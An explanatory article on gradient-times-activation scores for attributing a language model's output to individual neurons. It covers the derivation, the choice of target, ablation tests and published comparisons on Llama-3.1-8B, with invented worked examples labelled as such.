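# Gradient-times-activation scores for separating relevant from irrelevant neurons

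## Neurons, activations and the question attribution asks

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how much a single neuron in a neural network contributed to one output on one input. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of such networks, use these scores to narrow a language model's hundreds of thousands of neurons to a list short enough to examine. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that people who can trace a model's computation may find reasoning steps the model never puts into words, which helps them oversee it. The meanings of "neuron" and "contribution" here depend on how a language model computes its next word.

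### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the standard design for language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the prompt "Diagnostic services play an" through Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. The model gave "essential" a probability of 0.75.

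The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed vector with 4,096 entries (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It then applies 32 layers in turn. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at any token position is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This sum is called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) build their account of the transformer around it in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, because a sum can be separated into the contribution of each component.

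Two blocks in each layer add to the stream. The attention block moves information between positions. For a given position, each attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream. Without attention, no information about "services" or "play" could reach the position of "an", where the model makes its prediction. The feed-forward block (often called the MLP) works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

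A normalisation step before each block rescales the vector to keep its size in a stable range. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. This complicates attribution a little because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a larger contribution from one component slightly shrinks the others.

The feed-forward block has three steps:

1. It multiplies the normalised vector by a weight matrix, which yields a longer list of numbers: 14,336 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.
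2. It applies a nonlinear function to each number separately.
3. It multiplies each resulting number by an output vector belonging to that slot alone, and adds the sum of all these scaled vectors to the residual stream.

A **neuron** is one of the 14,336 slots after step 2. Its **activation** is the number in that slot at a given token position in a given prompt. For example, neuron 11,888 in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B (counting layers from zero) might have an activation of 2.0 at the token "an" and 0.1 at the token "play" (these values are invented). Llama's version of step 2 has a gate. The block computes two numbers per neuron, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. The product is the activation, and it can be negative.

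Ferrando and colleagues argue that the block's nonlinear function gives a reason to treat these slots as the units, rather than some other set of directions in the same space. Without that function, one could rotate the list of 14,336 numbers in any way, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and leave the model's output unchanged, so no single slot would mean anything in particular. Because the function acts on each slot separately, it removes this freedom and makes individual slots more likely, though not certain, to be meaningful. Many researchers hold that models spread their concepts across many neurons, and they train separate networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to find better units. Arora and colleagues dispute that such networks are always necessary.

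After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

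A neuron can therefore influence the output in two ways. Its scaled output vector stays in the residual stream until the end, where the unembedding matrix converts it directly into higher logits for some tokens and lower logits for others. The vector is also part of the input to every later layer, so it affects what their attention heads and neurons compute. For a neuron in layer 2, most of the effect may well come through these later layers.

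### Target, gradient and ablation

A next-token distribution has one number for each token in the vocabulary, but attribution needs a single number to explain, the **target**. In the example above, the target could be the log-probability of "essential". Shilov and colleagues use the log-probability of the token the model ranks first. Arora and colleagues study subject-verb agreement, so for the prompt "The parents" their target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

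Which neurons count as relevant depends on whether the attribution target is a logit, a logit difference or a log-probability. A neuron that promotes verbs in general raises the logits of "are" and "is" by similar amounts, so it contributes little to the difference between them, even though it matters to the logit of "are". Log-probability also depends on the logits of other tokens, so a neuron can raise the log-probability of "essential" without changing its logit, by lowering the logit of "important".

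The **gradient** is the rate at which the target changes when one activation changes slightly and the model computes everything after it as usual. If raising the activation of neuron 11,888 from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the log-probability of "essential" by 0.003, the neuron's gradient is 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3. This gradient is with respect to activations on one particular prompt, with the model's weights held fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update them.

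**Ablation** replaces a neuron's activation with a reference value and reruns the network to measure what changes. For example, setting the activation of neuron 11,888 to zero might lower the log-probability of "essential" by 0.5, or barely change it. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the activation, whereas ablation makes a large one, so the two may disagree.

Zero is the simplest reference value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the neuron's average over a dataset slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. A third option, called activation patching, is to use the activation from a run on another prompt. In their example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark, and patching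 in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model keeps track of the language. A neuron's contribution is therefore always relative to the chosen reference value.

Ablation also gives meaning to two words that people often confuse. A group of neurons is **necessary** for an output if ablating the group changes the output. It is **sufficient** if keeping the group while ablating the other neurons under test preserves the output. Shilov and colleagues apply both tests to six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". To test necessity on "Diagnostic services play an", they set the six activations to zero, and the model's first choice changes from "essential" to "crucial", which does not fit the article. To test sufficiency, they keep the six neurons, plus four that rank high on a large share of all prompts,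 and set the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers to zero. Attention and the other 26 layers work as normal. The test therefore measures whether the neurons are sufficient within those layers when the rest of the model is intact, not whether six neurons could produce the word by themselves.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with toy circuits in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs only one of them, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B alone is also enough. If C needs both, A is necessary but not sufficient.

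Another of their toy examples shows the risk of overinterpreting a single neuron. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron then raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. If an experimenter runs the model on random words and inserts only this neuron's activation from the original prompt, the model predicts "Prize" again, because the activation already carries the result of the attention head's work. In normal operation, though, the head is just as necessary as the neuron.

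### How much did this neuron contribute?

The attribution question is how much a neuron contributed to a given output on a given input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a model component's contribution as the size of the change in the target when the component's activation on one prompt is replaced with its activation on a reference prompt, averaged over many pairs of prompts. For a single prompt and a fixed reference value, this is the size of the effect of ablating the component.

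This question is easy to confuse with the question of what the neuron responds to. To find that out, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and collects the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest. If all of them contain the word "an", the neuron responds to "an", but this doesn't show whether anything later in the network depended on the neuron in a particular case. For example, a neuron that responds to "an" may well be active on the phrase "to give you an", which strongly suggests that the next word is "example". Yet Shilov and colleagues found that ablating all six of their neurons hardly changes the prediction on common expressions like this one, presumably because the rest of the model is already confident of the word.

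Attribution measures what a neuron contributed to a particular output, not what it could do if its activation were changed. Researchers test the latter by steering, which means setting an activation to a value they choose and observing the output. Arora and colleagues did this with prompts that require the model to get from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate step, and they could change the answer by steering them. A neuron whose activation is zero on some prompt contributed nothing to that output relative to a reference value of zero, even if forcing the activation to 10 would change the output dramatically.

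The three questions require different experiments. A neuron's score on one prompt measures only its contribution on that prompt. Describing what the neuron does in general requires scores from many prompts.

### The cost of asking it exactly

Researchers estimate a neuron's effect instead of measuring it directly by ablation because each ablation needs its own forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, so ablating them one at a time takes that many forward passes for one prompt at one token position. The number grows with prompt length and model size. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model. It also grows with the number of prompts. Shilov and colleagues scored neurons on ten million prompts, and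 ablating every Llama neuron on that many, at the final position alone, would have taken about 4.6 trillion forward passes.

Gradients avoid this problem because a single backward pass computes all of them. The backward pass starts from the target, computes how sensitive it is to the last layer's vectors, uses that result to compute the sensitivities one layer earlier, and continues down to the first layer, producing every neuron's gradient along the way. According to Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Recording the activations in one forward pass and computing the gradients in one backward pass therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes, compared with 458,752 forward passes. The gradient-times-activation score combines each neuron's activation and gradient into an estimate of its contribution.

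The comparison is slightly unfair to ablation, as Nanda admits of his own figures, because one can ablate large pieces of the model first and subdivide only those that matter. Gradient-based estimates still save enough computation to determine which method people use in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses them for its large-scale analysis because they score all components at once.

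Fast estimates and exact tests also work well together. Kramár and colleagues rank components with a gradient-based estimate, then run the real intervention on those at the top. An unimportant neuron with a high score wastes only one test before the researcher discards it, but an important neuron with a low score is never tested, so the researcher doesn't learn that it was missed.

Even a short list of neurons can contain two kinds of noise. Some neurons are irrelevant despite their large activations, because changing those activations barely changes the target. General-purpose neurons do affect the target, but they score high on so many unrelated prompts that finding them on the list reveals little about any one prompt.

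## How the score is derived and computed

For one neuron on one prompt, the target can be written as a function f of the neuron's activation h, with the rest of the model running as usual. The neuron's contribution relative to a reference value of zero is f(h) − f(0). The gradient-times-activation score estimates f(0) from the slope of f at h instead of rerunning the model.

### A straight-line estimate of ablation

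A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at a chosen point. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for neurons that support knowledge of particular cultures, and they expand around the activation the neuron actually had. For any other activation u, the line gives

f(u) ≈ f(h) + (u − h) × df/dh

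where df/dh is the gradient at h. Setting u to zero and rearranging gives the score:

f(h) − f(0) ≈ h × df/dh

The left side is how much setting the neuron to zero lowers the target. The right side depends only on the activation and the gradient.

The exact version also subtracts a term from the right side, equal to half of h squared times the second derivative of f at some activation between zero and h. This term is zero if f is a straight line between zero and h, and it can be large for a very active neuron because h is squared. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, drop it mostly because it takes a lot of computation. They add that ReLU, the nonlinear function that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, tends to keep the term small.

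Nothing in the derivation requires zero. With any reference value r, the same steps give

f(h) − f(r) ≈ (h − r) × df/dh

When r is the neuron's activation on another prompt, computing the score is called attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. It requires two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass, as *SAGE* (2024) notes. For a component whose output is a vector, such as an attention head, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) takes the dot product of the gradient and the change in that vector.

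Attribution patching papers usually reverse the difference, writing it as the change in the target when r replaces h. A neuron that supports the answer then gets a negative score, so it helps to check the convention before comparing results. Papers also differ on where they take the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes it on the reference prompt's run, which estimates the effect of inserting the original activation into that run. This estimate may differ from one that uses the gradient on the original run, because the slope of f may differ between the two runs.

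### Three neurons, three rankings

Suppose three neurons have these activations and gradients on some prompt:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Neuron B ranks first by activation alone, C by gradient alone, and A by the product of the two. B is active but irrelevant, because setting it from 8 to 0 would lower the target by only about 0.08. A's activation is one-sixteenth of B's, but setting A to zero would lower the target by about 2.

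Another reason to prefer the product is that activation and gradient each depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network, while the product is always in units of the target. Suppose someone multiplies neuron A's activation by 100, by scaling the weights that feed it, and divides its output vector by 100. The network still computes the same function, but A's activation is now 50 and its gradient is 0.04. A therefore overtakes B in the activation-only ranking and drops far behind C in the gradient-only one, although its product is still 2.

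C's score of zero is exact even if f is nonlinear, because C's activation is already 0 and ablating it changes nothing. The target can still be sensitive to C, since the gradient of 6 implies that raising C's activation to 0.1 would raise the target by about 0.6.

C's silence can matter even though a reference value of zero always gives a silent neuron a score of zero. If C averages 0.5 over a dataset and the experimenter uses that average as its reference value, its score becomes (0 − 0.5) × 6 = −3. This is interpreted to mean that the target would have been higher if C had been as active as usual. If A and B keep zero as their reference, C now has the largest score of the three in magnitude.

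### Earlier forms of the score

The idea predates deep learning. In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to know which units they could remove from a small network. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this for n units on p training patterns takes about n × p runs, so they looked for an approximation.

The derivation starts with an imaginary gate on each unit's output, a number α that multiplies the activation. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence. The derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1, with its sign reversed, estimates the unit's relevance. By the chain rule, this derivative is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation. Since α stays at 1, computing the score requires no retraining or extra parameters.

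One test had four inputs, and only the first was needed to get every answer right. That input had an exact relevance of 5.36 and an estimated relevance of 0.46, while the other inputs were close to zero on both measures. The estimate was highest for the right input but too low by a factor of more than ten.

Molchanov and colleagues at NVIDIA also arrived at the gradient-times-activation product in 2016, while working to shrink image classifiers. They removed feature maps, each of which holds the activations of one filter at every position in the image. Their classifier, VGG-16, has 4,224 feature maps and therefore 2^4,224 possible subsets, too many to test, so they removed one map at a time. They took the gradient of the training loss and ranked maps by the magnitude of the product.

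They took the magnitude for a reason specific to pruning. After enough training, the gradient of the cost averages about zero over the dataset, so an older method, Optimal Brain Damage, ignored the first-order term and used second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that individual examples can still have large positive and negative products when the average is zero, and that the average magnitude reflects how widely these products spread. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage was 30 times slower at estimating importance. The zero average isn't a problem for attribution on a single prompt, because training doesn't push the gradient of the logit difference between "are" and "is" toward zero.

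Around the same time, researchers were multiplying gradients by inputs to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains that the product improves on the plain gradient by using the sign and strength of the input, but still fails where the network saturates.

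Shrikumar and colleagues also showed that the original form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards by fixed rules, gives the same result under certain conditions. LRP splits a neuron's score among the neurons feeding it, in proportion to each one's activation times its connecting weight. It divides each of these products by their total, which is the receiving neuron's activation. That activation is also a factor in the receiving neuron's score, so it cancels. After these cancellations, the score is the scored neuron's activation times the weights along the active paths, which together make up the gradient. The argument requires piecewise linear units such as ReLU, and the totals must include the biases (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums).

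*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses a similar score to produce heatmaps over images. It averages the gradient over all positions of a feature map, multiplies the whole map by that average, sums over the maps and discards negative values. Because it averages before it multiplies, the value at one position no longer estimates the effect of ablating the activation there.

### Which target to use

A raw logit is a risky target because only differences between logits affect the predictions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes the logits' gradients if that amount varies with the activation. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit changes the logits' input gradients while leaving the loss and its gradients unchanged.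 The same argument applies to a hidden activation.

Consider a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "are" and "is", and a neuron with activation h = 2. The logit of "are" is 1 + h and the logit of "is" is 1, so the logits are (3, 1) and "are" has a probability of 0.88. Now build a second model by subtracting 2h from both logits. Its logits are (−1, −3), and "are" still has a probability of 0.88. In fact the two models give the same probabilities for every value of h, so no ablation of this neuron could tell them apart by their predictions. The scores are:

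| Target | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 2 | −2 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 2 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "are" | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With the raw logit as the target, the same neuron appears to support "are" in one model and oppose it in the other. With the logit difference or the log-probability, the added function cancels before anyone takes a gradient. (The log-probability score is an underestimate: ablation lowers the log-probability by 0.57, because the softmax curves.)

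Such a function is easy to hide in a language model. Adding one fixed vector to the unembedding weights of every token shifts all logits by the same amount, which depends on the final residual vector and hence on the neurons that write to it. This can also happen unintentionally. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that separate training runs may produce models that behave alike near a given input but have very different logits.

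Grad-CAM starts from the raw score before the softmax, according to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect of this choice by adding the same term to all of an image classifier's logits. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

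Raw logits don't usually go this wrong in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain why ordinary classifiers have orderly, informative logit gradients when nothing in the predictions requires it. They suggest that the logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class. The gradients would then be informative about something other than how the model tells classes apart, and a sensible-looking heatmap wouldn't be strong evidence that the raw logit was the right target.

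For people who want to keep a single logit, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the average weight over all classes from each class's weight in the last layer. This amounts to using the logit minus the mean logit, so a neuron that raises every logit equally correctly scores zero.

The remaining choice is between log-probabilities and logit differences, and they are more closely related than they look. Write z for a logit, p for a probability and y for the token to be explained. The gradient of the log-probability of y is

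d log p(y)/dh = Σ p(j) × d[z(y) − z(j)]/dh

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The log-probability score is thus a weighted sum of logit-difference scores, one for each rival token, and the weights are the rivals' probabilities. A researcher who has a particular rival in mind, such as "is" against "are", should use the logit difference. For open-ended text, where no single rival stands out, the log-probability avoids having to pick one.

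The same formula shows a drawback of using the log-probability: when p(y) is close to 1, all rival tokens have tiny probabilities, so every neuron's score is tiny too. With only two possible tokens, this shrinks all scores on the prompt by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, but the prompt counts less in averages over many prompts. Using the probability itself multiplies each score by p(y), so scores approach zero both when p(y) is close to 1 and when it is close to 0.

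Mozer and Smolensky found that the choice of target can reverse the ranking. They trained a network with two hidden units, one for a rule that accounted for fifteen cases and one for a single exception. With the absolute error as the target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, whose gradient shrinks to zero as the output approaches the correct answer, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The network learned the exception last, so its error there was still large enough to dominate. How much the choice of target changes the ranking in a real language model would have to be measured.

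### Signs, positions and datasets

A positive score means that the neuron raised the target, and a negative score means that the neuron lowered it. Ranking neurons by signed score and keeping the top ones selects those that produced an answer. Ranking by magnitude also includes neurons that lowered the target, which is useful for finding everything the output depended on but misleading if the reader assumes that every neuron on the list raised it.

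On a single prompt, discarding the sign of a score loses only the direction of the effect. When scores are averaged over several prompts, the result also depends on whether the sign is discarded before or after averaging. If a neuron scores +3 on one prompt and −3 on another, the magnitude of the average is 0, but the average of the magnitudes is 3. Molchanov and colleagues average the signed products over the positions of a feature map, take the magnitude, and then average over examples, so opposite effects cancel within an image but not between images. In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) take magnitudes before any averaging. They study a network that estimates the state of radio channels between vehicles. Because a score from one transmission frame reflects that frame's noise, they average over 500 frames to make the scores more stable.

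In a language model, every neuron has an activation and a gradient at each token position, because activity at early positions can reach the final prediction through attention. There are several ways to reduce these scores to one number:

- Keep only the final position. This finds neurons that act at the point of prediction and misses those that worked earlier in the prompt.
- Add the scores over all positions. To first order, the sum estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero everywhere in the prompt at once.
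- Take the largest score. This favours a neuron that was important at one token, however quiet it was elsewhere.

Yamamoto and colleagues take the largest score across token positions. They distrust measures based on how often a neuron is active because cultural content doesn't appear in every token of a text. Averaging scores over positions would dilute that content in much the same way. But the maximum ignores negative scores. A neuron with scores of 0.3, −2 and 0.1 at three positions gets 0.3, although its total effect was to lower the target.

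Each neuron's combined score is a weighted sum of its scores on 12,701 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. The target is the probability of the correct answer, and that probability is also the question's weight, on the grounds that a confident correct answer should contain more reliable information.

Weighting the scores by p, the probability the model gives the correct answer, partly defeats the purpose of the weighting, because the scores are already computed from the gradient of p. If the model divides its probability between two answers, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, so each weighted score is p²(1 − p) times the logit-difference score. This factor peaks at 0.148 when p = 0.67, then falls to 0.081 at p = 0.9 and 0.0098 at p = 0.99, which is close to its value of 0.009 at p = 0.1. A question the model answers with near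 certainty therefore counts about as little as one it gets badly wrong. Weighting the logit-difference scores by p would come closer to the stated aim.

In gated feed-forward blocks like Llama's, each activation is the product of a gate and a second number, so one must also choose which value to score. Multiplying value by gradient gives the same score for the product, the second number, and the gate after its nonlinear function, but generally a different score for the gate before that function. Yamamoto and colleagues define their feed-forward neurons by the gate's value before the function, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores for the product.

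The following pseudocode scores all neurons at the final position, with a logit difference as the target:

```
put the model in evaluation mode
total[layer, neuron] = 0

for each prompt:
    run the model forward, saving h[layer, position, neuron]
    target = logit[answer] - logit[rival]      # at the final position
    g = gradient of target with respect to h   # one backward pass
    score = (h - r) * g                        # r is often 0
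    total += score[layer, last position, neuron]

mean = total / number of prompts
sort neurons by mean, largest first
```

To sum over positions instead, the line that adds to the total would first add up the scores at every position. Prompts in the same batch don't affect one another, so an implementation can add their targets together and run a single backward pass for the batch. Evaluation mode matters because some networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) notes that with dropout active, separate passes switch off different units, so the saved activations and the gradients would come from different networks.

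### When the scores add up to the output

Under one condition, the scores of all neurons in a layer, with zero as the reference value, add up exactly to the target. The condition is that multiplying all of the layer's activations by a positive number α multiplies the target by α as well. Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous. Differentiating f(αh) = α f(h) with respect to α, where h now stands for the whole list of activations, and then setting α = 1 gives

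h₁ × df/dh₁ + h₂ × df/dh₂ + … = f(h)

A network of ReLU units without biases meets the condition, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. For example, let f = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂) with activations 3 and 1. The output is 5, the gradients are 2 and −1, and the scores are 6 and −1, which sum to 5. With a bias of 1 inside the ReLU, the output rises to 6 but the scores still sum to 5. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the difference between the output and the summed scores equals the sum of each bias times its gradient, here 1 × 1. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applies this decomposition layer by layer to VGG-16 and reports how much of a class's score comes from activations and how much from biases.

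Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, connect the sum to integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the reference value to the actual one. Integrated gradients always accounts for the whole change in the output, but it typically takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. They prove that for a positively homogeneous network and a reference value of zero, the simple product gives the same answer with one gradient computation. If scaling the input by α scales the output by α to the power k, the product is k times too large and must be divided by k. For example, f = h₁ × h₂ has k = 2. With activations 3 and 2, the output is 6 but each neuron scores 6, so dividing by 2 gives each neuron a share of 3.

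Transformers don't meet the condition, because information in the residual stream bypasses any given layer's neurons, the attention weights come from a softmax, and the smooth nonlinear functions in Llama's neurons don't scale in proportion to their input. RMSNorm also causes a problem. Doubling the vector just before the final RMSNorm leaves the logits unchanged, because the divisor doubles too. The right side of the equation above then becomes zero, so the scores of that vector's entries sum to essentially zero for any target. Treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass makes this last step linear and restores the sum. In general, though, activation-times-gradient scores for hidden units don't add up to the output, as *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) notes in its comparison with integrated gradients.

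Even when the scores sum exactly to the output, individual scores can still be wrong. For example, ReLU units without biases can compute the larger of two activations. If the activations are 3 and 2, the gradients are 1 and 0, so the scores are 3 and 0, which sum to the output of 3. But ablating the first neuron lowers the output only to 2, the second neuron's activation, so the first neuron has an ablation effect of 1 despite its score of 3.

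## Active neurons that do not affect the output

Neuron B in the earlier example had an activation of 8, but setting it to zero would have barely changed the target. A neuron that responds to the topic of a text can easily be strongly active and have little effect too. Suppose a neuron is active throughout an article about football and raises the logits of words such as "goal" and "midfielder". After "The referee looked at", the next token is probably "the". The neuron is still strongly active, so an activation-only ranking puts it near the top, even though the model would predict "the" just as confidently without it.

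### Why the gradient is close to zero

Suppose the football neuron has an activation of 6, and each unit of activation raises the logit of every football word by 0.5 and leaves all other logits alone. The target is the log-probability of the next token. By the earlier formula, its gradient is the rate at which that token's own logit rises, minus the probability-weighted average rate over the whole vocabulary. The same neuron then gets very different scores on two prompts from the article (the numbers are invented):

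| | "The referee looked at" → "the" | "The midfielder passed the" → "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 6 |
| Total probability of football words | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| Gradient | 0 − 0.001 × 0.5 = −0.0005 | 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Activation × gradient | −0.003 | 0.9 |
| Exact contribution, by ablation | −0.001 | 1.9 |

On the first prompt, football words have so little probability that raising their logits barely lowers the probability of "the". On the second, they are the main candidates, and the neuron raises the probability of "ball" relative to all other tokens. An activation-only score is 6 on both prompts. Gradient times activation underestimates the effect on "ball" by about half because softmax is nonlinear, but it clearly separates the two cases.

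This example ignores later layers. If a later neuron used the topic to choose between "the" and "his", the gradient would include that effect and the football neuron would keep a sizeable score. Multiplying by the gradient therefore removes a topic neuron only on prompts where the target is insensitive to it.

### Earlier evidence from image networks

Researchers studying image classifiers had already noticed that a channel (another name for a feature map) can be active without being relevant to the output. They often show what a channel has learned by displaying the images on which its activation is highest. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) object that the classifier may not use the channel on some of those images. They propose choosing images by relevance, computed with LRP, instead.

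They illustrate the problem with a unit that outputs ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative. With weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of zero, activations of x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3 give a sum of −2, so the unit outputs zero and both inputs get zero relevance. The ordinary gradient is also zero here, because the ReLU is flat for negative sums. Weaker activations of 2 and 0.5 give a sum of 1, so the unit is on and both inputs get some relevance. In the first case, zero relevance is correct for x₁, since removing it would leave the unit off, but misleading for x₂, since removing it would raise the sum to 4 and switch the unit on.

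Achtibat and colleagues also measured the correlation between activation and relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Across the neurons of one channel, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was 0.111, so average activation accounted for about 1% of the variation in average relevance. These neurons all apply the same filter, so differences in scale between neurons can't explain the weak correlation. For a single strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547, so activation accounted for about 30% of the variation in relevance.

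So the same neuron tends to be more relevant when it is more active, which is a reason to keep activation in the score. Comparing different neurons by their activation is much less informative. The evidence is weak because it comes from one channel and one neuron, and because it compares activation with another estimate instead of with the effect of ablation.

### Finding groups and testing them

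Shilov and colleagues compared several scores in Llama-3.1-8B and judged them by ablation. Their method looks for groups of neurons that recur together across many prompts, on the assumption that a better score leads to more groups that pass causal tests. It has three steps:

1. For each prompt, compute the magnitude of every neuron's activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's first choice, at the final position only. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt. The last two layers are left out because the scores there are less concentrated in a few neurons.
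2. Link two neurons if they appear on the same prompts' lists more often than their individual frequencies predict. Over ten million prompts, two neurons that each appear on 10,000 lists should coincide about 10 times by chance. The strength of a link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real count exceeds the expected one. Links need a count of at least 5 and a z-score of at least 8, which in this example takes roughly 35 coincidences.
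3. Divide the resulting graph into groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of neurons with strong links among themselves. A resolution setting controls how finely it divides the graph. Shilov and colleagues ran six settings and pooled all groups of up to 128 neurons.

They also set aside 17 neurons that appear on the lists of more than 20% of prompts, which they call "always on".

Neurons can appear together regularly without being responsible for the prediction, so each group then goes through three tests. All of them use the KL divergence, which measures how far ablation moves the next-token distribution from the original and is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 0.82, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to 0.50. The tests change activations only at the final position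 and only in a chosen set of layers that contain members of the group:

- Necessity: set the group's neurons in those layers to zero. The divergence must be at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: set all other neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones. The divergence must be at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: set all neurons in those layers to zero, including the group, again except the always-on ones. The divergence must be at least 0.7.

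The sufficiency test is meaningful only if the prediction depends on those layers, which the layer test checks. If it didn't, any group would seem sufficient, because removing everything else would change nothing.

A prompt counts as explained if one group passes all three tests on the same set of layers. The explanation is only partial because the rest of the model stays intact. In the full run, groups explained 10.3% of held-out prompts, which were not used to find the groups.

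### Comparing the scores

For the comparison, Shilov and colleagues repeated the method at a scale of one million prompts with eight different scores, always taking the top five neurons per layer. They kept the tests, the thresholds and the always-on neurons the same. Then they added groups one at a time, always choosing the group that explained the most new prompts, and counted how many of 852,263 prompts the first 10,000 groups explained:

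| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, model's first choice as target | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, actual next token as target | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, margin between top two tokens as target | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
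| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

None of the three scores without a gradient did better than shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by taking the groups from the best run that explained at least one prompt and randomly swapping neurons between them within each layer. The swaps preserved the number of neurons each group had in each layer and the number of groups each neuron belonged to.

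The shuffled groups therefore still consisted of neurons that the gradient-times-activation score had selected. This makes them a harder baseline to beat than neurons drawn at random from the whole model, and activation may still carry some information about relevance. But grouping neurons by when they are active together was no more useful than randomly grouping neurons that often matter. The small gap between 2.72% and 2.91% should be given little weight, because Shilov and colleagues found that the groups depend on the data used to build the graph.

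The arbitrary scale factor in each activation, shown by the rescaling of neuron A, is evidently not the main reason the activation-only score performs poorly. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector cancels this factor and gives the size of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. That score explained 2.74% of prompts, practically the same as activation alone. Standardising each activation against the neuron's own average and spread also removes the factor, and it did slightly worse. A neuron can add a large vector to the stream and still have little effect on the target, and only the gradient contains information about that effect.

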